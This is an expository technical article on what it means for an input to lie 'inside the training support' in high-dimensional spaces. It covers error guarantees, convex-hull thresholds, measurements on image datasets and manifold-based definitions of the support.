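# What counts as inside the training support in high-dimensional input spaces

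## What "inside the training support" means and what a guarantee needs from it

In machine learning, the training support is the part of the possible inputs that a model's training data represent. A model's accuracy on its training examples is evidence only about similar inputs, so engineers who want to guarantee that a model will never err by more than a certain amount, for instance in a robot or a power grid, usually limit the guarantee to inputs that resemble the training data. This requires a definition of "resemble" that a computer can apply to a new input.

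Several definitions of "inside the training support" are in use, and they differ most when the inputs have many dimensions. An input is a list of numbers, and its dimension is the length of the list. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Intuitions from drawings on paper, such as "in among the data points", often fail in such a space.

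### The distribution and the training sample

Statisticians distinguish the data from the probability distribution μ that they are drawn from. For every region A of the input space, μ(A) is the probability that an input falls in A. Nobody observes μ directly. Developers have only the training sample, the N inputs x₁, …, x_N on which they trained the model. They usually assume independent sampling, meaning that each input is drawn from μ independently of the others, so their probabilities multiply.

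P(x₁ ∈ A₁, …, x_N ∈ A_N) = μ(A₁) × … × μ(A_N)

The training sample can also serve as a distribution in its own right. Vu, Bachoc and Pauwels (2019), in *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function*, write it as N equal point masses:

μ_N = (δ(x₁) + … + δ(x_N)) / N

Here δ(x) stands for the distribution that puts all its probability on the single point x.

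Many distributions have a density p, which is probability per unit of volume. The probability of a region A is the integral of the density over it, μ(A) = ∫_A p(x) dx. A distribution whose inputs all lie on a curve in the plane has no density, because the curve has no area.

The usual distance between two inputs a and b is the straight-line one:

‖a − b‖ = √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (a_d − b_d)²)

This distance does not always match human judgements of similarity. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding 0.01 to all 3,072 numbers in the small photograph moves it a distance of about 0.55, although few people would notice the change. Changing a single pixel, which is three of those numbers, from black to white moves it about 1.7.

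### Why the literal definition fails at both ends

Mathematics already has an exact notion of the support of a distribution. A point x belongs to it if every ball around x, however small, has positive probability:

supp(μ) = {x : μ(B(x, r)) > 0 for every r > 0}

B(x, r) is the ball of radius r around x. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) uses this definition and includes a short proof that the resulting set is closed, meaning it contains its boundary. In ordinary input spaces, this set is the smallest closed set with probability 1.

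The support of a Gaussian distribution is the whole space. Its density falls off very fast but never reaches zero, so every ball has positive probability. In one dimension, a value 40 standard deviations from the mean has a density below 10⁻³⁴⁷ and still lies in the support. A guarantee for all inputs in the support of Gaussian data would have to cover every possible input. Adding Gaussian sensor noise to data from any other distribution also makes the support the whole space.

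The training sample fails in the opposite way. The support of μ_N consists of N isolated points. Any other input has a ball around it that contains none of these points, so an input is outside the support unless it exactly repeats a training example. If μ has a density, a new draw repeats a training example with probability zero, so a guarantee limited to the sample would almost surely not apply to it.

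Without some assumption about μ, more careful statistics cannot always recover the true support from a finite sample either. Suppose that one input in a billion comes from a Gaussian and the rest come from a cube. The support is then the whole space, but a sample of a million inputs has a 99.9% chance of containing nothing from the Gaussian, in which case it looks the same as a sample from the cube alone.

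A usable definition has to lie between the two extremes. An early one from statistics, which *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets* (2017) describes as simple and natural, is the union of small balls around the data points. The region shrinks to the training sample as the radius of the balls approaches zero, and expands to the whole space as the radius grows without limit. The data alone do not determine which radius to use. A recent estimator in *Learning Without Training* (2026) also covers the data points and the area near them. On a toy data set of two interlocking crescents in the plane, the estimated region split into separate pieces, and one label per piece was enough to classify every point correctly. Other candidates are a low-dimensional curved surface, a region of high density, and closeness in a trained network's internal representation.

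The oldest candidate in everyday use is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points with non-negative weights that sum to one. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) calls a prediction interpolation when the new input lies in the convex hull of the training sample, and extrapolation otherwise. Many machine learning researchers also use "interpolation regime" to mean that a model fits its training data with zero error. The two meanings are independent, since a network with zero training error can receive an input far outside the hull, and a straight line that misses most of its data points can receive one well inside. From here on, "interpolation" has only the geometric meaning.

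### The form of a support-restricted guarantee

A support-restricted guarantee has two parts. One is a bound on the error throughout a stated region R:

for all x in R: ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε

In this formula, f is the true function, g is the learned model and ε is a fixed number. The other part is a membership test, a procedure that decides whether a given new input lies in R. The guarantee does not cover inputs outside R.

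In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) use a neural network g to approximate a function f that takes a robot's current state and a control command and returns its next state. They look for a "trusted domain" in which f and g differ by at most ε, then plan movements that stay inside it. They tested the method on learned models of a quadrotor drone and a seven-jointed robot arm. With a baseline planner that used the same learned models but ignored the error bound, the system could stray from its plan and become unsafe.

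Such a guarantee is much stronger than good test accuracy. A model that is right on 99.9% of test inputs may be wrong by any amount on the rest, whereas the bound above holds everywhere in R. The guarantee may still come with a confidence level, because the designers have to estimate some of the quantities behind it. Knuth and colleagues estimate three, each with a chosen probability ρ of being on the safe side, so their guarantee holds with probability at least ρ³, which is about 0.86 for ρ = 0.95. This is the chance that the whole guarantee holds, not the share of inputs on which the model is accurate. Each ρ is itself valid only in the limit of very many samples, because the statistical theorem behind the method describes only that limit.

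A safe membership test errs towards rejection, because wrongly accepting an input is worse than wrongly rejecting one. Rejecting an input that lies in R makes the system somewhat less useful, but accepting one outside R makes the system rely on a bound that does not exist.

How can anyone bound the error at inputs that nobody has tried? Data alone cannot do it. For any input outside the training sample, there are functions that agree with f on every training example and differ from it at the new input by as much as one likes. Every support-restricted guarantee that reaches beyond the sample therefore rests on some assumption about how f behaves between the data points. A common one is that the function has a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how much the output can change per unit of distance between inputs:

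‖h(a) − h(b)‖ ≤ L ‖a − b‖ for all a and b in the region

If the error h = f − g has Lipschitz constant L, a small error at a training example limits the error nearby. The constant depends on the region. For example, h(x) = x² has L = 2 between 0 and 1, L = 20 between 0 and 10, and no Lipschitz constant on the whole line. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021), a follow-up to the robotics work, states explicitly that its error bounds hold only if L is valid over the entire trusted domain. It also replaces the single ε with a bound that varies by location and is tighter near training points where the model is accurate, so a planner can prefer routes where the model is more reliable.

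The question of the region also matters for guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that aims to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. These approaches combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the world model. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the thesis of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, Dalrymple writes that the typical property to prove is that if precondition A holds at one time, the probability of outcome B at a later time lies within a certain range. When part of the world model is a neural network trained on data, A has to include the condition that the network's inputs lie where its error has a known bound. Otherwise the conclusion can be false even if the proof contains no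 mistakes. Dalrymple's plan accordingly includes a monitor that checks during operation whether incoming data fit the model, and a backup policy in case verification of the main one fails. For a learned component, such a monitor needs something like a membership test. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI systems had improved so quickly that a dedicated team to train specialised ones was no longer worth funding. The programme's revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), starts with cybersecurity but still covers systems with learned components and keeps the run-time monitor and the backup controller.

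### Four demands on a definition

A region that is to carry a guarantee of this kind has to meet four demands: coverage, checkability, an error bound and persistence.

Coverage means that the region accepts most new inputs from the same source as the training data, or μ(R) ≥ 1 − α for some small α. Without coverage, the guarantee may be true but almost never apply. Balestriero and colleagues found that in high dimensions the convex hull leaves out nearly every new input, so it has poor coverage. Developers can measure coverage fairly easily by holding back some data and counting how many of those inputs the region rejects. If it accepts all of 3,000 fresh, independent inputs, they can be 95% confident that it rejects fewer than about one in a thousand.

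The region must also be checkable from finite data, which is difficult in high dimensions. Statisticians have worked on estimating supports for more than half a century, but the error rates of their estimators worsen steeply with dimension. Vu and colleagues cite a result for the union of balls: under regularity conditions, the largest gap between the estimated and the true support shrinks roughly as (log N / N)^(1/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the dimension. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the gap takes four times as much data in two dimensions, about a thousand times as much in ten, and about 10³⁰ times as much in a hundred. These figures apply to supports that fill out the space, and the support may be easier to estimate when the data have a simpler structure.

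Computation is a separate obstacle. Vu and colleagues study a membership test that considers all polynomials up to a chosen degree that equal 1 at a point z. The score of z is the smallest average square that any of these polynomials has over the training sample, and the test accepts z if the score passes a threshold. The score is low far from the data, where a polynomial can equal 1 at z and stay near zero on the whole sample, and higher in the midst of the data, where it cannot. The test takes little computation when there are few dimensions, and their illustrations use two and six. CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs with 3,072 numbers each, has 50,000 training examples, but polynomials of degree two in that many dimensions already have 4,723,201 terms, and the method needs at least as many training examples as terms.

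The third demand is that membership in R should imply a bound on the error. A region can have excellent coverage and a fast membership test and still fail this demand, because a description of where the inputs lie contains no information about f. A bound also requires information that relates an input's location to the error, such as a Lipschitz constant for f − g. Enlarging R covers more inputs but may increase ε, and can never reduce it, because ε is the worst-case error over R.

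The last demand is persistence, meaning that the guarantee should keep holding while the system runs. Unlike a photo classifier, a robot's controller influences its own next input, so its inputs are no longer independent draws from μ. Even a small risk of leaving the region adds up. If a system stays inside with probability 0.999 at each step, independently of earlier steps, it has only a 37% chance of staying inside for a thousand steps. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) study controllers that learn by copying an expert. They write that the properties of learned systems are "guaranteed only for the empirical distributions supported by the training data", and they trace departures from those distributions to two sources. First, the controller copies the expert imperfectly, and its small errors carry it into states the expert never visited.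 Second, disturbances and errors in the model can push it off course even if the copy is perfect.

To keep the machine inside the trusted domain at every step, Knuth and colleagues steer only towards points at least ε inside its edge. The true next state differs from the predicted one by at most ε, so the machine cannot leave the domain in a single step, and the same argument applies at the next step. The argument works only because they already have an error bound for the whole domain and assume that the true dynamics contain no randomness.

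## The convex hull, and why almost every new input falls outside it

The convex hull is the simplest region to put around a training sample. A new input x lies in it if there are weights λ₁, …, λ_N with

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1

For one-dimensional data, the hull is the interval from the smallest training value to the largest. In two dimensions, it is the polygon inside a rubber band stretched around the data points. The same definition works in any number of dimensions, but when there are many, the hull contains few new inputs.

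### The case for the hull

The convex hull has no parameters to tune because it depends only on the training sample, whereas a union of balls requires a radius and a density region requires a threshold.

In one special case, the hull also comes with an error bound. Suppose that the error h = f − g is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant, as it is when both the truth and the model are straight lines. The error at a weighted average of training points is then the same weighted average of the training errors:

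|h(x)| = |λ₁h(x₁) + … + λ_N h(x_N)| ≤ max |h(xᵢ)|

So no input in the hull has a larger error than the worst training example, while the error can grow without limit outside the hull. The argument fails if h is curved, but it helps explain why people who work with nearly linear models trust interpolation more than extrapolation.

King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, turned the hull into a practical check for political scientists. They were worried that a statistical model returns a prediction for any input at all, however remote. If a linear model puts the value of one more year of education at $1,000 of annual income, it also puts the value of fifty more years at $50,000. Two models can fit the same data equally well and still disagree widely about such a case. King and Zeng assume that models g₁ and g₂ have Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂ and give nearly the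 same answer at a point x* in the middle of the data. It follows that, approximately,

‖g₁(x) − g₂(x)‖ ≤ (L₁ + L₂) ‖x − x*‖

More disagreement is therefore possible farther from the data. Points outside the hull are generally farther away than points inside, so checking whether a point is outside the hull gives a quick warning of possible disagreement.

Statisticians already knew this criterion but rarely applied it to more than one or two variables, because they thought they had to construct the hull first. The hull can have on the order of N^(d/2) flat faces, which is more than 10¹³ for 7,000 records with seven variables. King and Zeng avoid constructing it by using a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to check whether suitable weights exist. The program has one unknown weight per training point and d + 1 equations, one for each coordinate and one to make the weights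 sum to one. Ordinary software solves it in seconds, even with many variables. If no such weights exist, some flat boundary separates x from the whole training sample.

King and Zeng tried the check on a data set about the collapse of states, in which each record describes one country in one year. They changed the form of government in a record, kept the other variables (such as infant mortality and openness to trade) the same, and tested whether the altered record was in the hull of the real ones. Canada as an autocracy in 1996 fell outside, as did Saudi Arabia as a full democracy in the same year. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 and Hungary as a full democracy in 1989 fell inside. When they changed every autocracy to a full democracy and vice versa, only 28.4% of the 5,814 altered records were in the hull, so any estimate of the effect of democracy based on all these cases would depend heavily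 on the choice of model.

In 2008, critics proposed other measures that rely on assumptions researchers cannot test with the data. King and Zeng (2009) accepted in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* that their own check may be too conservative if those assumptions are true, but replied that researchers usually cannot know whether they are.

Frequent rejection is useful in this application because an altered record may resemble no country that ever existed. A support-restricted guarantee, however, has to cover most genuine new inputs, and the hull stops containing most of them as the number of dimensions grows.

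### Why new Gaussian points fall outside

The effect is easiest to derive for Gaussian data. Suppose the N training points and the new point x come independently from the standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, so every coordinate is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1.

The squared length of x is the sum of d squared coordinates, each of which is 1 on average, so the length of x is close to √d. For d = 100, it is about 10 and almost always between 8 and 12.

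We can measure each point's position along the unit vector u = x/‖x‖, which points from the origin toward x. The new point is at ‖x‖ ≈ √d, and a training point xᵢ is at u·xᵢ. Because the Gaussian is the same in every direction and xᵢ is independent of x, u·xᵢ has a standard one-dimensional Gaussian distribution, whatever d is. Most training points therefore lie between −2 and 2.

Even the furthest training point is not much further out. The probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds t is at most ½e^(−t²/2), so among N training points, the expected number beyond t is at most (N/2)e^(−t²/2). This bound falls to one half at t = √(2 ln N), which is about 4.7 for N = 50,000.

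A weighted average cannot lie further along the axis than the furthest of the points that go into it:

u·(λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N) = λ₁(u·x₁) + … + λ_N(u·x_N) ≤ max u·xᵢ

If the new point sits at 10 and no training point gets past 4.7, no weighted average of training points can equal the new point, so it lies outside the hull. In general, this happens when

√(2 ln N) < √d, or equivalently N < e^(d/2)

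A sample of 50,000 points falls below this threshold at about 22 dimensions, and a sample of a trillion at about 55. In 100 dimensions the threshold is about 5 × 10²¹ points. For Gaussian data with 3,072 coordinates, the number in a CIFAR photograph, it would be about 10⁶⁶⁷.

The same argument gives a bound for any particular N and d. Averaging (N/2)e^(−‖x‖²/2) over all possible new points x contributes a factor of 1/√2 for each coordinate, so

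P(x lies in the hull) ≤ (N/2) · 2^(−d/2)

With 50,000 training points in 100 dimensions, the probability that a new input falls inside their convex hull is at most about 2 in 100 billion. With a trillion points, it is still below 1 in 2,000.

The threshold e^(d/2) is only a minimum, because its derivation considers a single direction. A new point may fall within the training points' range in that direction but outside it in another. In seven dimensions the threshold is 33 training points, but in simulations by Balestriero and colleagues, it took about 250 to give a new Gaussian point an even chance of lying inside the hull.

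### How the threshold depends on the distribution

Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018) prove in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* that, for Gaussian data, the number of points N needed for the convex hull to contain a new point grows with the dimension d at the rate e^(d/2), a result they trace to earlier work by Pivovarov. For any small fixed δ > 0, as d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull tends to 0 if N stays below e^((1/2 − δ)d), and to 1 if N stays above e^((1/2 + δ)d).

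A general version of the projection argument explains what happens with other distributions. Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid (1992), in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*, consider all the half-spaces that contain a point x, where a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Let q(x) be the smallest probability that any of them has. If the training sample misses such a half-space, x is outside the hull, so

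P(x lies in the hull) ≤ N · q(x)

They also prove a partial converse for the cube. If q(x) is at least q for nearly every x in the cube, a sample somewhat larger than d²/q is enough for the hull to fill nearly the whole cube. The sample size needed thus depends on how small a slice of the distribution one can cut off at a typical point.

For points spread evenly through a cube, Dyer and colleagues find a threshold of about 2.14^d. The threshold is much higher for a ball, because almost all of its volume lies just under the surface. In 100 dimensions, half the volume of a ball of radius 1 is more than 0.993 from the centre, and a flat cut at that distance removes a cap with only about 10⁻⁹⁵ of the volume. If no training point falls in the cap, a new point at its base lies outside the hull. Bonnet and colleagues prove that the threshold for the ball grows like d^((d+1)/2), which is faster than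 any fixed number raised to the power d.

The simplex, the generalisation of the triangle to d dimensions, has sharp corners and behaves more like the cube. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, show that exponentially many points are enough to fill it. They also show that at least about e^(0.577d) points are needed, and conjecture that this is the exact rate.

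| Distribution of the points | Training points needed | Value for d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | e^(d/2) | about 5 × 10²¹ |
| Evenly in a simplex | at least e^(0.577d) | at least 10²⁵ |
| Evenly in a cube | 2.14^d | about 10³³ |
| Evenly in a ball | e^(((d+1)/2) ln d) | about 10¹⁰¹ |

These formulas hold in the limit of very large d and are only rough at d = 100. For the ball, an estimate based on the size of the cap is nearer 10⁹⁵ than 10¹⁰¹. No plausible refinement would bring any of these numbers down to the size of a real data set.

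These four shapes are not unusual. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) covers all log-concave distributions on bounded convex shapes, such as a uniform distribution or a truncated Gaussian. A distribution is log-concave if its log-density never curves upwards. For all of these distributions, the hull fills a significant share of the shape's volume only if the number of training points is at least exponential in d.

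For some distributions, the hull never contains a new input, however large the sample. If every input lies on the surface of a sphere, each one is outside the hull of all the others, because a weighted average of several different points on a sphere always lies strictly inside it. The corners of a cube have the same property. Dyer and colleagues found that the hull of randomly chosen corners contains nearly all of the cube's volume once their number exceeds about 1.213^d, or roughly 245 million for d = 100, yet even then it excludes every corner that is not in the training sample.

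### What Bárány and Füredi proved

The best-known statement of the high-dimensional result is the first theorem in the paper by Balestriero and colleagues, and half of it is wrong. According to the theorem, for points spread evenly through a ball, the probability that a new point lies in the hull tends to 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d and to 1 if N is above it. An earlier version of the paper made the same claim about Gaussian data. Both versions credit the result to a 1988 paper.

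In *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*, Bárány and Füredi (1988) study the probability that all N points in d dimensions are corners of their convex hull, meaning that no point lies in the hull of the others. This is different from the probability that one new point falls outside the hull. For every fixed δ > 0, they prove that the probability that all N points are corners tends to 1 if N = 2^(d/2)/d^δ and to 0 if N = 2^(d/2) · d^(3/4 + δ).

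The first half of the 2021 theorem follows from this. If N is below 2^(d/2)/d, the N sample points and the new point are almost certainly all corners of their common hull, so the new point lies outside the hull of the other N.

The second half does not follow. When the probability that every point is a corner tends to 0, at least one of the N points almost certainly lies in the hull of the others, but that could be only one point in a trillion. Similarly, two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday, but a newcomer probably doesn't share a birthday with any of them.

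For a new point from the ball to fall inside the hull, N has to reach the much higher threshold from Bonnet and colleagues, about e^(((d+1)/2) ln d). They state their result as the expected share of the ball's volume that the hull fills, which equals the probability that a new point drawn uniformly from the ball falls inside. In 20 dimensions, the 2021 theorem puts the transition at about 51 points, but the correct formula gives about 5 × 10¹³. In 100 dimensions, the two figures are about 10¹³ and 10¹⁰¹. The Gaussian version also fails, because e^(d/2) is about 2^(0.72d), far above 2^(d/2)/d.

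The mistake makes the paper's main claim, that new inputs in high dimensions practically never lie in the hull, look weaker than it is. In a ball, the amount of data needed for new inputs to lie in the hull grows even faster than exponentially with dimension.

### Curved data and affine dimension

Real data are neither Gaussian nor evenly spread. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so photographs may occupy a thin, curved part of the input space with far fewer than 3,072 degrees of freedom. One might hope the hull works well for such data.

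Balestriero and colleagues tested this hope with three kinds of artificial data. For each setting, they ran 500,000 random trials to estimate the probability that a new point lies in the hull. The first kind was ordinary Gaussian data in two to seven dimensions. The second came from a continuous curve that bends through all the dimensions of the space. The curve's intrinsic dimension is 1, since one number specifies a point's position on it. The third was Gaussian data on a flat four-dimensional subspace of a space with five, six or seven dimensions.

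For the Gaussian data and the curve, the number of training points needed for a fixed chance that a new point lies inside the hull grew exponentially with the dimension of the space, but extra dimensions made no difference for the flat data. The authors conclude that the number depends on the affine dimension (the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data), and that a low intrinsic dimension does not help.

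When data lie on a curve, every new point can fall outside the convex hull of the training points, however many there are. On the parabola y = x², for example, the line segment between any two points passes above the part of the curve between them. Every weighted average of several different points also lies above the curve, so a new point on the curve is outside the hull. The same holds in any number of dimensions for a curve whose first two coordinates trace a parabola.

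A high affine dimension does not always make the number of training points needed grow exponentially, however. A path made of d straight segments, each in a new direction, has affine dimension d, but a new point on the path lies in the hull if its segment has training points on both sides of it. Twenty training points per segment, or 20d in total, give a new point about a 90% chance of lying in the hull. The simulations stop at seven dimensions and use one type of curve, so they cannot establish a general law, and whether new inputs fall outside the hull on real data has to be measured.

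### Measurements on images

Balestriero and colleagues measured how often test images fall inside the convex hull of the training images. They used MNIST (handwritten digits of 784 pixels each), CIFAR, and ImageNet (over a million photographs). They reduced each image to between 1 and 147 dimensions, at most 5% of a full CIFAR image, either by keeping only a patch from the centre or by blurring the image and keeping fewer pixels. With both methods and on all three datasets, the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of dimensions grew, and it became negligible long before the images reached full size.

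The decline was slower for some datasets than for others, which the paper attributes to affine dimension. Patches of ImageNet photographs lie closer to a low-dimensional flat subspace than patches of MNIST digits do.

Dropping coordinates never moves a point out of the convex hull. If x is a weighted average of training points in all its coordinates, it is the same weighted average in any subset of them. A point outside the hull in 147 of 3,072 coordinates is therefore also outside it in all 3,072, so the share of new inputs inside the hull on a subset of coordinates is an upper limit on the share inside it in the full space.

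The next experiment moved from pixels to a network's internal representation. The authors passed the images through ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and took 512 internal activations for each image. They did this with one copy of the network that had random weights and another trained on ImageNet. For comparison, they also computed 512 random weighted sums of each image's pixels. From each list of 512 numbers, they picked 10, 20 or 30 at random. The table gives the percentage of test images in the convex hull of the training images.

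| Images | Representation | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | random sums of pixels | 83 | 12 | 0 |
| MNIST | untrained network | 94 | 21 | 0 |
| MNIST | trained network | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR | random sums of pixels | 89 | 41 | 15 |
| CIFAR | untrained network | 88 | 23 | 0 |
| CIFAR | trained network | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet | random sums of pixels | 81 | 48 | 22 |
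| ImageNet | untrained network | 91 | 30 | 3 |
| ImageNet | trained network | 90 | 26 | 1 |

With 10 numbers per image, the hull covers most test images in every representation. With 30, it covers at most 22%, even though the MNIST and CIFAR training sets have 50,000 images each and ImageNet's has a million. Training the network raised the share for MNIST, where the 14% figure has a margin of 12 points either way, but barely changed it for CIFAR and ImageNet. The percentages for 30 numbers are upper limits for the full 512-number representation.

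Even in moderate dimensions, a large sample does not ensure that new inputs fall inside the hull. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) examined data with as few as 23 dimensions and more than a million samples, and still found a considerable portion of the samples outside the hull.

Pictures of high-dimensional data often hide the effect. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular dimension-reduction methods to plot all the corners of a cube in eight or more dimensions in the plane. Each corner lies outside the convex hull of the others, but in the plots many appear to lie among the rest. These methods are designed to keep neighbouring points together, and they lose the information about which points lie inside the hull of others.

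### How far outside the test images lie

A point can lie just outside the hull or far from it. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured the distances. When all the pixels were used, every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR, lay outside the hull of its training set. Each test set has 10,000 images, so if these are independent draws, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new images would fall inside the hull.

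For each test image, Yousefzadeh looked for the nearest point of the hull, again choosing non-negative weights that sum to one, but now to minimize ‖x − (λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N)‖. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the furthest test image was about 3,500 from the hull. The hull's diameter, which is the distance between the two training images furthest apart, was 13,621. The average distance between two training images was 4,838, and the smallest was 701. The greatest distance to the hull was therefore about a quarter of the hull's diameter, but nearly three quarters of the average distance between training images. Yousefzadeh calls this a moderate degree of extrapolation.

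Moving a test image to the nearest point of the hull noticeably changes its content, including the object it shows. The nearest point is usually a blend of a small number of training images, 26 in one example.

The distances show that the test images are related to the training images even though they are outside the hull. When Yousefzadeh randomly shuffled the pixels of all the images, the test images were still outside, but their distances to the hull were orders of magnitude larger. Completely random points in the same space were even farther away. Hull membership is the same in all three cases, so it can't distinguish a normal photograph from noise. Yousefzadeh also cites earlier work in which distances to the separate hulls of the ten digit classes, in a reduced space of 100 dimensions, predicted the correct label for more than 98.5% of MNIST test images.

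In a trained ResNet, all the CIFAR-10 test images were outside the hull in an internal layer with 4,096 dimensions and in a later one with only 64. Some researchers reply that one should take the hull in the few coordinates that describe the underlying manifold. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes most predictions in those coordinates as close to interpolation.

### What follows from the result

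In high dimensions, the convex hull of the training set covers too few new inputs. A guarantee limited to the hull of the CIFAR training set would apply to almost no new photographs.

Engineers could add a margin by accepting every point within some distance of the hull, but they would have to choose that distance, and the hull would lose its advantage of needing no tuning. The margin would have to be about 3,500 to include every CIFAR-10 test image. The resulting region would also contain every point within 3,500 of any blend of training images, and most of those points look nothing like a photograph.

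Balestriero and colleagues also conclude that extrapolation in this sense is "not necessarily to be avoided", because image classifiers do very well on test images even though practically all of those images are outside the hull. This is correct, and the classifiers' performance refutes the idea that networks succeed only because new inputs lie in the hull.

A network that does well on new inputs outside the hull may still do badly elsewhere outside it. If the hull has almost no probability under μ, the average error over new inputs outside the hull is essentially the ordinary test error. That error reflects only the inputs that μ produces, which are a tiny part of the space outside the hull. The same space also contains noise, pictures of unknown objects and images that an adversary has altered. Yousefzadeh distinguishes moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training set from extrapolation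 beyond that scope, and notes that a network trained on CIFAR-10 may confidently classify a handwritten digit as a cat. The digit and an ordinary new photograph of a cat are both outside the hull. A useful definition of the training support would have to separate them, perhaps by distance to the training points, which *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) found more informative about errors than hull membership.

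### The empty middle

The hull can also have the opposite fault and contain large regions with no data. Suppose a vehicle's controller learned from recordings made in towns at 20 to 50 km/h and on motorways at 110 to 130 km/h. If speed is the only input, the hull is the interval from 20 to 130 km/h, so a membership test accepts 80 km/h even though every recorded speed differs from it by at least 30 km/h.

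A point can be inside the convex hull and still be far from the training data. This happens in the plane when the training points form two round clusters of radius 1, centred 20 units apart. The hull is a long strip that includes both clusters and everything between them. The midpoint between the two centres is a weighted average of training points, so it is in the hull, but the nearest training point is at least 9 units away. If the model's error is zero at every training point and has Lipschitz constant L, the error at the midpoint could still be as large as 9L.

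More data do not fix this, because as the sample grows, its hull approaches the hull of the support, which includes the gap between the clusters. King and Zeng note that the hull matches the support almost exactly when the support has no gaps, and they recommend a second check when it might have some. This check counts the training records close to the new point, measuring distance as the difference in each variable divided by that variable's range, averaged over all variables. In the democracy data, even altered records inside the hull had, on average, only about 8% of the real records within a distance of 0.1.

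Outliers make the problem worse. Adding a point to the training sample can enlarge the hull but never shrink it, so a single corrupted record far from the rest extends the hull to include everything between that record and the other data. King and Zeng assume that researchers have already removed outliers. This is a serious assumption for a safety guarantee, because if an outlier remains, the hull test can wrongly accept an input.

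The convex hull of a set of training images includes, by definition, the pixel-by-pixel average of a ship photograph and a frog photograph from the set, and the grey blur that results from averaging the whole set, although neither looks like a real photograph. A new, ordinary photograph of a frog is almost certainly outside the hull.

Developers who control how they collect training data could make the hull cover new inputs by spreading the training points much more widely. Bonnet and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a family of bell-shaped distributions that has the Gaussian as a limiting case. If the training points spread much more than √d times as widely as the new inputs, about 3d ln d of them are enough for the hull to contain nearly every new input. For d = 100, that is only about 1,400 points. But the training points can then be too far from the new inputs to help estimate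 the error there. If they spread 100 times as widely, the new inputs are about 10 units from the centre, while the training points are about 1,000 units away.

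## Support as a low-dimensional manifold

The manifold hypothesis holds that natural data vary in only a few ways, so the inputs lie on or near a manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Supporters of this view therefore think that the straight lines used to form the convex hull are the wrong way to define what lies between training points in natural data.

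Suppose a camera photographs a cup on a turntable every 10 degrees of rotation. Each photograph is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, but the angle alone determines which point it is, so the photographs lie on a closed curve. On the manifold view, a new photograph at 15 degrees is inside the support because it lies on this curve, halfway between two training photographs. It generally lies outside the convex hull of the training photographs, because a weighted average of photographs is a multiple exposure, which no single angle produces.

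*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) attributes the low-dimensional structure of some high-dimensional data to constraints from physical laws. Its examples include images of an object under changing light and camera position, and the sounds of speech. It also cites a study of 3-by-3-pixel image patches, which are points in nine dimensions but lie close to a two-dimensional surface called the Klein bottle.

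In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn credits the machine learning researcher François Chollet with suggesting that "interpolation" should often mean interpolation on the manifold. Freeborn thinks this account and that of Balestriero and colleagues are both probably right, but that networks probably extrapolate poorly beyond the manifold. If so, the manifold is a natural boundary for a guarantee.

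### How thick the region can be

Real inputs contain noise and almost never lie exactly on a smooth surface M, so the region needs some thickness. It consists of all points within a distance τ of the surface:

M_τ = {x : dist(x, M) ≤ τ}

Here dist(x, M) is the distance from x to the nearest point of M. Sensor noise sets a lower limit on τ. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each input value moves a CIFAR photograph about 0.55 away from M, so a τ well below 0.55 would reject nearly all such photographs.

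The upper limit on τ is the reach of the surface M, which Fefferman and colleagues define as the largest number r such that every point less than r from M has a unique nearest point on M. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally far from all of its points. If τ is 1, the region within τ of the circle fills in the hole.

A surface has a small reach if it bends sharply or passes close to itself. In a horseshoe whose tips are 0.2 apart, the point midway between the tips has two nearest points on the horseshoe, so the reach is at most 0.1, however gently the rest of the horseshoe bends. If τ is 0.1 or more, the region within τ of the horseshoe joins the tips, and a membership test accepts inputs in the empty gap between them. If τ is below the reach, the region keeps the holes and gaps of the surface.

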